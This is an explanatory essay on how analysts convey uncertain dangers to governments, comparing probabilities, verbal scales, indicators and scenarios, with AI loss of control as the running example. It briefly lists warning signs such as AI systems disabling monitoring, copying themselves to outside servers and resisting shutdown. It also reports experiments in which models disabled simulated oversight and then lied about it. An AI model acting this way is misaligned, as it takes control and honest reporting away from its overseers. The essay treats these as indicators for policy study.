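# Communicating AI risk to policymakers: indicators, warnings and scenarios compared with single probabilities

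## Ways to tell a policymaker about an uncertain danger

Governments often must decide how to respond to dangers that may never arrive, such as a surprise attack or a pandemic. The officials who decide usually rely on analysts to describe the danger. An analyst can state a probability, choose a word such as "unlikely", list signs to watch for, explain what would follow if a particular event occurred, or describe a whole course of events. Intelligence agencies have argued about these choices since the early Cold War, and weather forecasters have worked out much of the mathematics. People who advise governments on advanced AI now face the same choices.

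One AI danger described in all of these forms is loss of control, in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. Official definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents an earlier edition of that review alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If people could not shut a system down for one afternoon, that would arguably count as loss of control under the European definition but not under the review's. Two experts who expect the same events could therefore report different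 probabilities of loss of control because they define it differently.

Loss of control is also different from "doom". According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, since people might survive in a world they no longer run. The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to calculate it. Each figure reflects one person's judgement about timelines, technical difficulty and government competence.

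### Loss of control in five forms

An analyst briefing a minister could put the danger in any of these ways:

| Form | What the analyst might tell the minister |
|---|---|
| Point probability | "The chance of a loss of control by 2035 is 2%." |
| Verbal probability term | "There is a remote chance of a loss of control by 2035." |
| Indicator list | "Watch for AI systems that disable their monitoring, copy themselves to outside computers or resist shutdown." |
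| Conditional warning | "If a company lets a system that evades monitoring manage its own computing resources, expect trouble shutting it down." |
| Scenario | "In 2031 an AI system that runs data centres copies itself to rented servers abroad. Its operators notice nine days later." |

A point probability is a single number without a range. A minister can compare 2% with other risks and with the price of a precaution, but she doesn't learn where the number came from or what would change it. An average can also hide disagreement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. A minister who heard only "5%" would not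 know that some researchers had given much higher answers.

A verbal probability term is a word or phrase that stands for a chance, and some agencies tie their terms to published percentages. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets rules for US intelligence agencies and was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines "remote" as 1% to 5%. Without such a scale, policymakers have to supply their own numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses looser wording, stating that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to merit attention. That is an honest description of the disagreement, but "likely enough to merit attention" could mean one in five or one in a thousand.

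An indicator is a development, named in advance, that would suggest a danger is approaching. An indication is evidence that it has happened. The distinction comes from military warning. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for three decades, regretted in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that non-specialists so often blur it. For her, an indicator was a step that an adversary should or might take before attacking. In the AI case, "a system copies itself to outside servers" is an indicator, and a server log showing that one did so is an indication. The international review lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception and autonomous replication, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* builds a graded warning system on a similar list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that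 tracking such precursors makes risk assessment more concrete. From a list of indicators, a minister learns what her staff should look for, but not how worried to be when they find it.

A conditional warning has the form "if X is observed or done, expect Y", sometimes with an action attached. The international review uses this form when it lists three things that a loss of control would require: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them access and opportunity. This is useful to a government because it can make rules about access and permissions. But the warning doesn't give the minister the probability of X, or of Y given X. If she and her advisers agree beforehand that seeing X will start a review or a protective measure, X becomes a trigger.

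A scenario is a named, described course of events used for planning, with or without a probability. Officials can walk through one and discover, for example, that nobody has the authority to disconnect a data centre. But detail can make a scenario more persuasive, even though each added detail (the year, the rented servers, the nine days) can only make the whole story less probable. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, reports that constructing a detailed scenario for an unlikely event usually led CIA analysts to take the event a little more seriously, and psychological experiments have shown the same effect.

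### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

A 2% judgement may rest on a century of records or on a chain of theoretical arguments. Analysts use the term "analytic confidence" for how well founded a probability judgement is, and they state it separately from the probability. ODNI asks analysts to explain both but forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

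Likelihood and confidence are still connected. A 2024 research note from the US National Intelligence University (NIU) illustrates this with two imaginary countries. It makes sense to say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not to say with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade", because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. Similarly, an expert needs good grounds to call loss of control virtually impossible, just as they would to call it virtually certain.

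Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about two in every hundred events that she rates at 2% will occur. The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 2% scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 if nothing happens and (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 if the event occurs. Over many forecasts, people can expect their best average score if they state what they really believe. Weather forecasters use the score routinely; *Predictability and economic value*, for instance, charts a version of it for European forecasts made one to ten days ahead.

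There is no comparable record for loss of control. If it hasn't happened by 2035, a forecaster who said 2% will get a Brier score of 0.0004 and one who said 10% will get 0.01. Both scores are excellent, even though the second forecaster thought the danger five times as likely. Officials can only check such forecasters on other questions and guess how far their skill carries over. This is a weakness of using numbers in the AI debate, but indicator lists have it too. An indicator such as "Watch for systems that resist shutdown" can't be scored at all, because it is compatible with every outcome.

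### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs C and averts a loss L that the danger would otherwise cause. If the danger has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, while acting costs C whatever happens. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which gives the cost-loss rule:

take the precaution when p > C/L

If an emergency pause in an AI project costs $5 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion, the threshold C/L is 5%, so the pause isn't worth its cost at a probability of 2%. A reporting requirement that cost $100 million and averted the same loss would have a threshold of 0.1%, so at 2% it would be well worth its cost. The official therefore needs to know only whether the probability is above or below C/L, and for cheap precautions that may be obvious even when experts disagree a great deal about the exact probability.

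The rule has two limits that matter for AI. First, it minimises the average loss over many occasions, but a government may get only one. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that a user who wants to avoid very large losses, rather than keep the average low, should tolerate more false alarms. In its weather example, the best rate of false alarms rises from 8% of harmless days to 23%. Second, if someone puts a large enough value on the loss from human extinction, C/L shrinks to almost nothing and the rule recommends nearly any precaution at nearly any probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes the reverse approach and examines how high a p(doom) a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth.

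### What an indicator adds

Suppose a minister's analysts put the probability of danger at 2%, then learn that an AI system has disabled its own monitoring. They judge that this indicator would appear in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others.

Picture 1,000 AI projects, of which 20 are heading for a loss of control and 980 are not. The indicator appears in 16 of the 20 and in 196 of the 980. That makes 212 projects showing it, and 16 of those are dangerous. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence, is the same count written with percentages:

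P(danger, given the indicator) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.212 ≈ 7.5%

The calculation is quicker with odds. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in tests of the method on intelligence problems, explains that the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when the danger is real than when it is not. Here it is 80/20, or 4, so odds of 1 to 49 become 4 to 49, which is again about 7.5%.

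With the threshold at 5%, the indicator changes the decision, because the pause is worth its price only once the indicator has appeared. If the analysts look properly and don't find it, the probability falls to about 0.5%. Across the whole group of projects, never pausing costs an average of $2 billion per project and always pausing costs $5 billion. Pausing only when the indicator appears costs about $1.5 billion, including the losses from the four dangerous projects that the indicator misses. Stephenson gives the general condition under which acting on a warning costs less on average than never acting, and with these figures it requires a likelihood ratio above about 2.6.

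Of the 212 projects that the government would pause, 196 are harmless. An official who follows the indicator should know that about twelve in thirteen pauses will be false alarms, and that following it is still the right decision. She should hear this before the first one happens. The wording used to report the risk also matters. On the US intelligence scale, 2% is "remote" and 7.5% is "very unlikely". A busy minister might find both phrases reassuring, even though the evidence has nearly quadrupled the probability of danger and reversed the correct decision.

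The ratio of 80 to 20 in the example is the indicator's diagnostic value, which determines how far a sighting should move the probability. If harmless systems also disabled their monitoring 80% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 2%, however alarming the sighting looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory experiments in which models, told to pursue a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. As in the example, how worrying this is depends on how often a system that would never cause a loss of control would behave the same way under the same instruction. The review finds too little evidence to tell how such behaviour would carry over to real danger.

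A warning system therefore contains probability judgements even when it states none. Analysts who put an indicator on the list have judged that it is more common before a disaster than otherwise. If they also decide that three indications justify a higher alert level, they have judged roughly how much more common the indications are and assumed something about the danger's starting probability. Critics of the Bayesian method objected that analysts would never agree on the figures. Zlotnick gives the reply that analysts disagree under the traditional method too, and that their disagreement is no less serious when it is implicit.

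Counting indicators can also overstate the danger when the indicators overlap. Two independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a probability of 2% to about 25%. But if the second nearly always accompanies the first, it adds almost nothing. In Zlotnick's example, a large country has already threatened a small neighbour and put its forces on alert. If troops then move to the border, the odds barely change, because a country that was only bullying would probably move them too. Lists of AI indicators can lead to the same double counting, since a system that evades oversight will often deceive someone to do so.

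Still, an indicator with a known diagnostic value can be useful even when the prior is very rough. With a ratio of 4 and a threshold of 5%, seeing the indicator justifies the pause for any starting probability above about 1.3%, and not seeing it rules the pause out for any below about 17%. Experts whose estimates differed by a factor of ten within that range could all agree to pause if the indicator appears and carry on if it doesn't.

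### The case for signs that officials can check

People who prefer indicators have an argument that this mathematics does not touch. An official can't check a 2%. She can check a photograph.

Grabo makes the point with the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 a US intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba, and critics have blamed it ever since. Grabo argues that President Kennedy could not have acted even if the estimate had called the missiles highly likely, because he needed hard evidence to confront the Soviet Union and to justify himself to the American public and the rest of the world. She also cites inquiries by Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates board, and Roger Hilsman of the State Department. They found that policy officials trusted factual intelligence most and estimates least, partly because officials felt they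 could speculate just as well themselves. An official today has even more reason to distrust a single probability of existential catastrophe from AI, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites one prominent researcher who puts it at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero.

Grabo thought estimating probabilities was useful because it made analysts examine their evidence and expose their differences, but that it hardly mattered whether the answer was 75% or 65%. Her claim is about what moves a government to act, and she seems to be right about that.

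But the Cuban photographs persuaded people because almost nobody could think of a harmless explanation for them. In Bayesian terms, their likelihood ratio was enormous and everyone roughly agreed on its size, so there was no need to write it down. Few signs are this clear, even in war, where analysts have centuries of cases to learn from. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a planning session in which US military officers tried to define a clear and unmistakable indicator of an impending conflict. Each officer proposed one, and the others contested it. After more than 90 minutes, they were still arguing and getting angrier.

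## The 1951 Yugoslavia estimate and the scales of probability words

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Communist Yugoslavia had broken with Stalin in 1948, and the Soviet satellites around it were making military and propaganda preparations. The agencies wrote that they couldn't tell which course Moscow would choose, but that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

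Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, described the reaction to it in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had meant by "serious possibility". Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked his fellow board members the same question. One had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

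So the board members had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was more likely than not. Kent found this even more disturbing than the chairman's misreading. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing only on words. A precaution that cost half of what it would save in an attack would be worth taking if the chance of attack was 80%, but not if it was 20%.

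No attack came. The phrase "serious possibility" can't be scored against that outcome, but numbers can. If the board members had written theirs down, the one at 20% would have received a Brier score of 0.04 and the one at 80% a score of 0.64 (lower is better). A single case says little about who is the better forecaster, but 29 estimates might have begun to show it.

### Kent's table and the poets

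Kent and another board member, a lawyer named Max Foster, set out to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then gave this up. The evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and readers would have missed them anyway. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and settled on five bands:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
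| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

Kent left the word "possible" off this scale. He wanted analysts to use it only when something was neither certain nor impossible and they had no basis for giving odds, and he forbade them to attach an adjective to it. He wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible for any of them to win, even the one with three legs. He hoped that if analysts used "possible" sparingly and without modifiers, officials would take it as a cue to make contingency plans.

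Kent also noticed that negative phrases could mislead readers. If something grave has a 30% chance of happening, "improbable" is the correct term, but it will probably sound far more dismissive than the analyst intends. Kent therefore asked readers to think of such statements in terms of the chance that the event would happen. If they read in an estimate that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they should understand that there was about a one in four chance that he would try.

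Many of Kent's colleagues disliked the scheme. He called them "poets", in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself, and admitted he meant it as a mild insult. One of them replied that Kent was behaving like a sociologist, using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets valued phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for a flavour that the approved terms lacked. Kent answered that the writers were using these phrases to hint at odds they could not have defended in plain terms.

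Kent did concede one argument. He agreed, with regret, that there are probably as many "poets" among readers as among writers, and that these readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully the analyst constructs it. Nobody was going to tell the Director of Central Intelligence that his handwritten revision broke the rules, either. Kent dropped the idea of printing the table in every estimate and settled for nagging his associates one at a time.

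David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), published in the same issue of the CIA's journal, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts chose a percentage for each of 41 expressions, and the policy officers did the same for a shorter list. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one, and 16 of the 41 expressions met this standard. "Probably" was one of them, with 90% of analysts placing it within ten points of 75%. "Serious possibility" did not meet the standard because only 49% of analysts were near the most common answer. Their answers had two separate peaks, and the significant range ran from 25% to 95%.

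Policy officers generally read the expressions as lower odds than analysts did, which fits Kent's story. "Serious possibility" was an exception, which policy officers most often put at 70% and analysts at 60%. Only one of the 303 respondents thought that no expression on the list had a numerical equivalent, which is evidence against the poets' view, but Wark suspected that people who disliked the idea had not returned the form.

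### The scales now in force

US agencies took half a century to agree on percentages. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the issue came back after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. From about 2005, national estimates carried a text box that arranged probability terms along a line from "remote" to "almost certainly", without numbers. ODNI added the numbers in 2015, when it revised *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203). Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, and the current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

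| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
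| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Adjacent US bands share endpoints, so an event with a probability of exactly 5% is both "remote" and "very unlikely". The UK bands have six gaps of about five points each, which together take up nearly a third of the scale. The UK scale therefore has no term for a probability of exactly 50%, or for the 7.5% that the analysts in the earlier example reached after a system disabled its own monitoring.

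The two scales can also assign different words to the same probability. An analyst who puts the chance of something at 42% should write "unlikely" in Washington and "realistic possibility" in London. A minister who received both reports could easily take the American one as reassurance and the British one as a warning. Members of the public can't guess the definitions either. Defence Intelligence, which publishes British assessments of the war in Ukraine, explained terms such as "realistic possibility" for people who followed its updates.

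Both governments expect analysts to supply indicators as well as a probability term. ODNI asks them, where appropriate, to name indicators that would alter a judgement if detected, and the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) has a similar rule. The British standards also call for every judgement to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The UK government gives a conditional warning with no probability, "if X were to occur then Y might happen", as an example of wording that only seems to make a judgement.

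Neither scale has changed recently. ODNI approved its directive again in June 2023, with amendments on matters such as the role of its ombudsman, but did not change the probability bands. The Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives showed no replacement in July 2026. The UK government had not updated its yardstick page by June 2026.

The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, written after Tulsi Gabbard began cutting staff as Director of National Intelligence, suggests replacing the seven bands with four. The former US analyst who wrote it has written and edited thousands of assessments and reports that only a tiny percentage used the official framework, because seven bands require overly fine distinctions. That is useful testimony about how analysts work, but only the bands at the two ends are as narrow as five points,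 and those matter most for rare disasters. Under the proposal, "unlikely" would mean anything below 30%.

Confidence ratings may have more serious problems than the probability bands. NIU noted that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default for most products, and officials learn very little from a rating that rarely varies. NIU set out four options for the ratings: clearer guidance, a more rigorous basis, replacement, or no change.

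### What readers think the words mean

The largest experiment on such scales comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the evidence for governments, defines "very unlikely" as below 10%, "unlikely" as below 33%, "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested these terms on the public, as reported in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). They gathered almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that the writers intended, with a lower and an upper bound. Some participants could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the range printed next to the term.

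In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the average reading of "very unlikely" in this research was 41%. A scientist who used the term to all but dismiss an outcome would have left the average reader thinking it only slightly less likely than not.

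Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that participants' answers matched the IPCC's definitions 27% of the time with the table and still only 40% with the range printed in the sentence. The table helped so little partly because people opened it only about one time in eight. The IPCC's definitions are also confusing because the bands overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Some readers' views on climate change also influenced their answers.

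Budescu and three colleagues, including the intelligence researchers David Mandel and Mandeep Dhami, also tried changing the definitions to suit the readers. They used the American answers to find where people naturally draw the line between one term and the next, then checked the new boundaries against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of those answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends both redefining the terms and printing a range every time.

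Wintle and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on the US intelligence scale. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed them eight statements from real US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. A second could click through to the official table, a third could hover over the probability term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of the probability that the intelligence writers meant.

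The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges shared 10 points (5 to 15) out of 19 (1 to 20), for a score of 53%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this method penalises precision. The official range for "likely" is 55–80%, so a reader who takes it to mean 60–75% has understood it, but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data by measuring how much of the reader's range lay inside the official one, which gives that reader 100%.

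| What readers saw | Overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Overlap (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The last column comes from Wintle and colleagues. The brackets did far better than anything else on every measure. Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked on it, even though the survey was about what these words mean. An agency that prints its scale at the back of a report, or on a website, should assume that most readers won't look at it.

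Even so, almost one best estimate in five fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. "Unlikely" was the most problematic term in both the original analysis and the reanalysis. Answers varied more for the negative terms, which Kent had worried about, than for the positive ones. At the extremes, people again gave estimates closer to the middle, reading "almost no chance" as higher than the official range and "almost certainly" as lower.

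The order of word and number also seems to matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a European food-safety document, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". People who saw the word alone or before the number tended to apply the statement to outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, people's answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one. An earlier finding cited in the guidance helps to explain this. Many people take an "improbable" exam grade to be one that nobody has ever received, rather than one that few people receive.

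Few of these participants were officials, and officials might do better. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people who were good with numbers stayed closer to the official ranges. But Wintle and colleagues also cite a study of a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts whose understanding of the terms did not match the official scales. A study by Mandel, which they also cite, was more encouraging: readers' interpretations corresponded quite well with what a Canadian intelligence unit had meant. Printing the range beside the word prevents much of the misreading, and putting the number first would probably prevent more. Neither the US nor the UK scale requires analysts to do either.

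### Why agencies still prefer words

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, did try numerical probabilities. Its director, General Samuel Wilson, thought that if the weatherman could use percentages, analysts could too. According to Marchio, the DIA began a trial in January 1976. Analysts gave each judgement a percentage for its probability and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The DIA then asked 750 readers for their opinions. Only 128 replied, and most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. That July the DIA dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all the major judgements in one of its main product lines.

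The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and then faded, largely because the officials who had pushed for it moved on. Few people seem to have missed it. A study that year, based on interviews with 97 people who wrote or read intelligence, found that they were content with words such as "probably", although they admitted that readers interpreted them differently.

Several DIA analysts had warned that a percentage would make a hunch look more exact than it was. The UK government gives the same reason for using words today, saying that most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would seem too precise. That is a fair objection to a single figure but a much weaker one to a range such as 50–60%, and the yardstick already converts every term into a range of that kind. Readers who don't look up the yardstick have to supply their own numbers.

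Other reasons for using words instead of numbers have more to do with people than with evidence. Budescu notes that most people find words more natural. A DIA analyst from the 1970s told Marchio that percentages had not always worked well because some analysts lacked training and the agency did not consistently track how accurate their judgements were. Kent suspected that writers used phrases like "serious possibility" to appear to make an estimate without taking responsibility for it.

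Such habits can change. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts, between 2004 and 2011, wrote odds out of ten beside their probability words. The analysts resisted at first because they worried that readers would mistake the figures for scientific calculations, but they got used to the practice.

### Everything below 5%

Seven bands may be enough for most questions about troop movements or elections, but they work badly for catastrophes because many of the disputed probabilities fall into the bottom band. The US scale has no term for anything below 1%, and the UK's "remote chance" covers both a one-in-25 chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

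The British government cares about differences on this scale. According to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally qualifies for the government's national security risk assessment if there is evidence that it has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An intelligence report could use "remote chance" for both a risk that barely qualifies and one that is 5,000 times as likely.

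A probability word is sometimes precise enough to settle a policy decision. In the earlier example, a reporting requirement for AI companies was justified above a probability of 0.1%, and an emergency pause above 5%. An American official who hears "remote", which means 1% to 5%, can decide to require the reports and not to order the pause. A British official who hears "remote chance" can rule out the pause but still doesn't know whether to require the reports. If a third precaution is justified above 2%, neither official can decide whether to take it. Two experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.01% and 4% disagree by a factor of 400, but on the British scale both would call it a "remote chance".

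More words at the bottom of the scale might help a little. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%, and Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may need to be reserved for the most extreme probabilities. They also warn that readers may struggle to distinguish more than seven terms. Readers also interpret words for small chances as higher probabilities than intended. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. Budescu proposes redefining the terms to match such intuitions, but this would make the bottom band even wider.

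A more promising recommendation from Budescu is to let authors narrow the printed range whenever their evidence justifies it, so that "likely" could appear as "likely (65–75%)". An analyst could do the same at the bottom of the scale and write "remote chance (0.1–0.5%)", which would settle the British official's question about the reporting requirement. But so narrow a range is hard to justify when the event has never happened. Kent would have told an analyst who couldn't justify one to write only "possible". A minister could conclude from that word that a contingency plan is needed, but not how much to spend on it.

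## The search for bin Laden and the case for numbers

The board that wrote the Yugoslavia estimate used a phrase that concealed its members' disagreement. Sixty years later, President Obama's advisers expressed their disagreement in numbers, but he still found it confusing.

US intelligence officers were trying to determine whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. They had found the compound by tailing a man they suspected of being his former courier. The man had told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before". But the compound could have belonged to another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. Officials first told Obama about it in autumn 2010, and he asked them to find other ways of learning who lived there.

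In March 2011 President Obama met with several advisers to discuss how likely it was that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reconstructs the discussion from published accounts. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. The lowest figure came from a "red team", a group of analysts told to argue against the evidence.

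Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and later spoke of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He summed up the odds as roughly 50/50 and ordered the raid. On 2 May, US special forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

### Why the figures spread so widely

Morell said that the advisers were all looking at the same evidence and that their estimates differed because of past experience. When Obama asked him about the gap between 60% and 95%, he explained that the counterterrorism officers had a run of successes behind them and trusted their ability to find people, while his own work on Iraq had made him more cautious.

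In 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was still working on missiles and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and was stepping up some of this work. After the United States invaded the next year, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, describe what went wrong. The evidence on nuclear weapons was circumstantial, and analysts interpreted it in the light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour without making clear how much they were relying on that. The State Department's analysts dissented, doubting that some aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium, and nobody conclusively rebutted them.

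It wasn't clear what "high confidence" meant. Analysts might have thought the claim was 90% likely, or thought it was 60% likely and meant that most of them agreed. Morell later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

So in 2011 Morell was wary of another strong conclusion built on circumstantial evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser allow for the view that Iraq had no bearing on the house in Pakistan, and also for the view that Morell was usefully correcting his colleagues' optimism. Either way, Obama learned more from hearing the reason for the 60% than he could have from the figure alone.

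### Combining the estimates

Friedman, a political scientist, and Zeckhauser, an economist, think the correct way to handle the numbers was to average them, giving more weight to the more credible estimates. They ask the reader to imagine two urns of marbles, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. If you pick an urn at random and draw a marble, the chance that it is red is 60%. By the same logic, an official who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally credible should act as if the probability were 60%. If she finds the higher estimate twice as credible, she should act as if it were about 67%.

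This follows from the cost-loss rule. The average loss from doing nothing is p × L, so an even chance that p is 40% or 80% gives 0.6 × L, the same as a single estimate of 60%. The width of the range therefore doesn't affect a choice that she must make now.

The estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% average 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give less weight to the red team's 40%, since the team had orders to be sceptical. Leaving it out altogether raises the average to 78%. Obama's 50/50 was well below both averages. As Friedman said in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the president implicitly gave the most weight to the least credible estimates.

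People often lower an estimate to avoid disappointment. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that this confuses how likely something is with how bad it would be to be wrong. An official has good reason to fear a failed raid, but she should account for that fear when she weighs the outcomes. If her analysts have already lowered the probability to allow for it, she will count it twice.

Averaging estimates is appropriate only when everyone has seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both initially put the chance of war at 5%. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and raises their estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises theirs to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts should give an estimate above 40%. If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to share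 their evidence before anyone combines their numbers.

The economist John Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that Obama's later remark about disguised uncertainty shows he wasn't stating a probability. On Kay's view, "50/50" was closer to an admission that the president had to decide without knowing. That may well be what Obama meant, but he still had to choose, and by ordering the raid he showed that he thought the chance of success was high enough. A president willing to act at 50% would also have acted at 69%, so the confusion over the numbers probably made no difference to this decision. It could have made a difference if the raid had needed, say, a 60% chance to be worth its risks.

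### Three parts of confidence

Obama also had the option of waiting, and an average of the estimates couldn't tell him whether to take it. This is where analytic confidence comes in. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the usual ratings of low, moderate and high run together three separate things:

- **Reliability of the evidence** is how far the judgement rests on facts about the case, as opposed to the analyst's prior beliefs.
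- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely informed people could differ about the probability.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how far the estimate might move if analysts kept working for a given time.

Friedman and Zeckhauser compare Abbottabad with a case from 2007, when US intelligence concluded that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at a site called al-Kibar.

| | Abbottabad, 2011 | Al-Kibar, 2007 |
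|---|---|---|
| Probability | Estimates from 30% to 95% | Near-certainty that the site was military |
| Evidence | Circumstantial | Stronger, but no sign of the rest of a weapons programme |
| Range of opinion | Wide | Narrow |
| Prospect of learning more | Poor | Good, with years to spare |
| President's decision | Raid | No strike |

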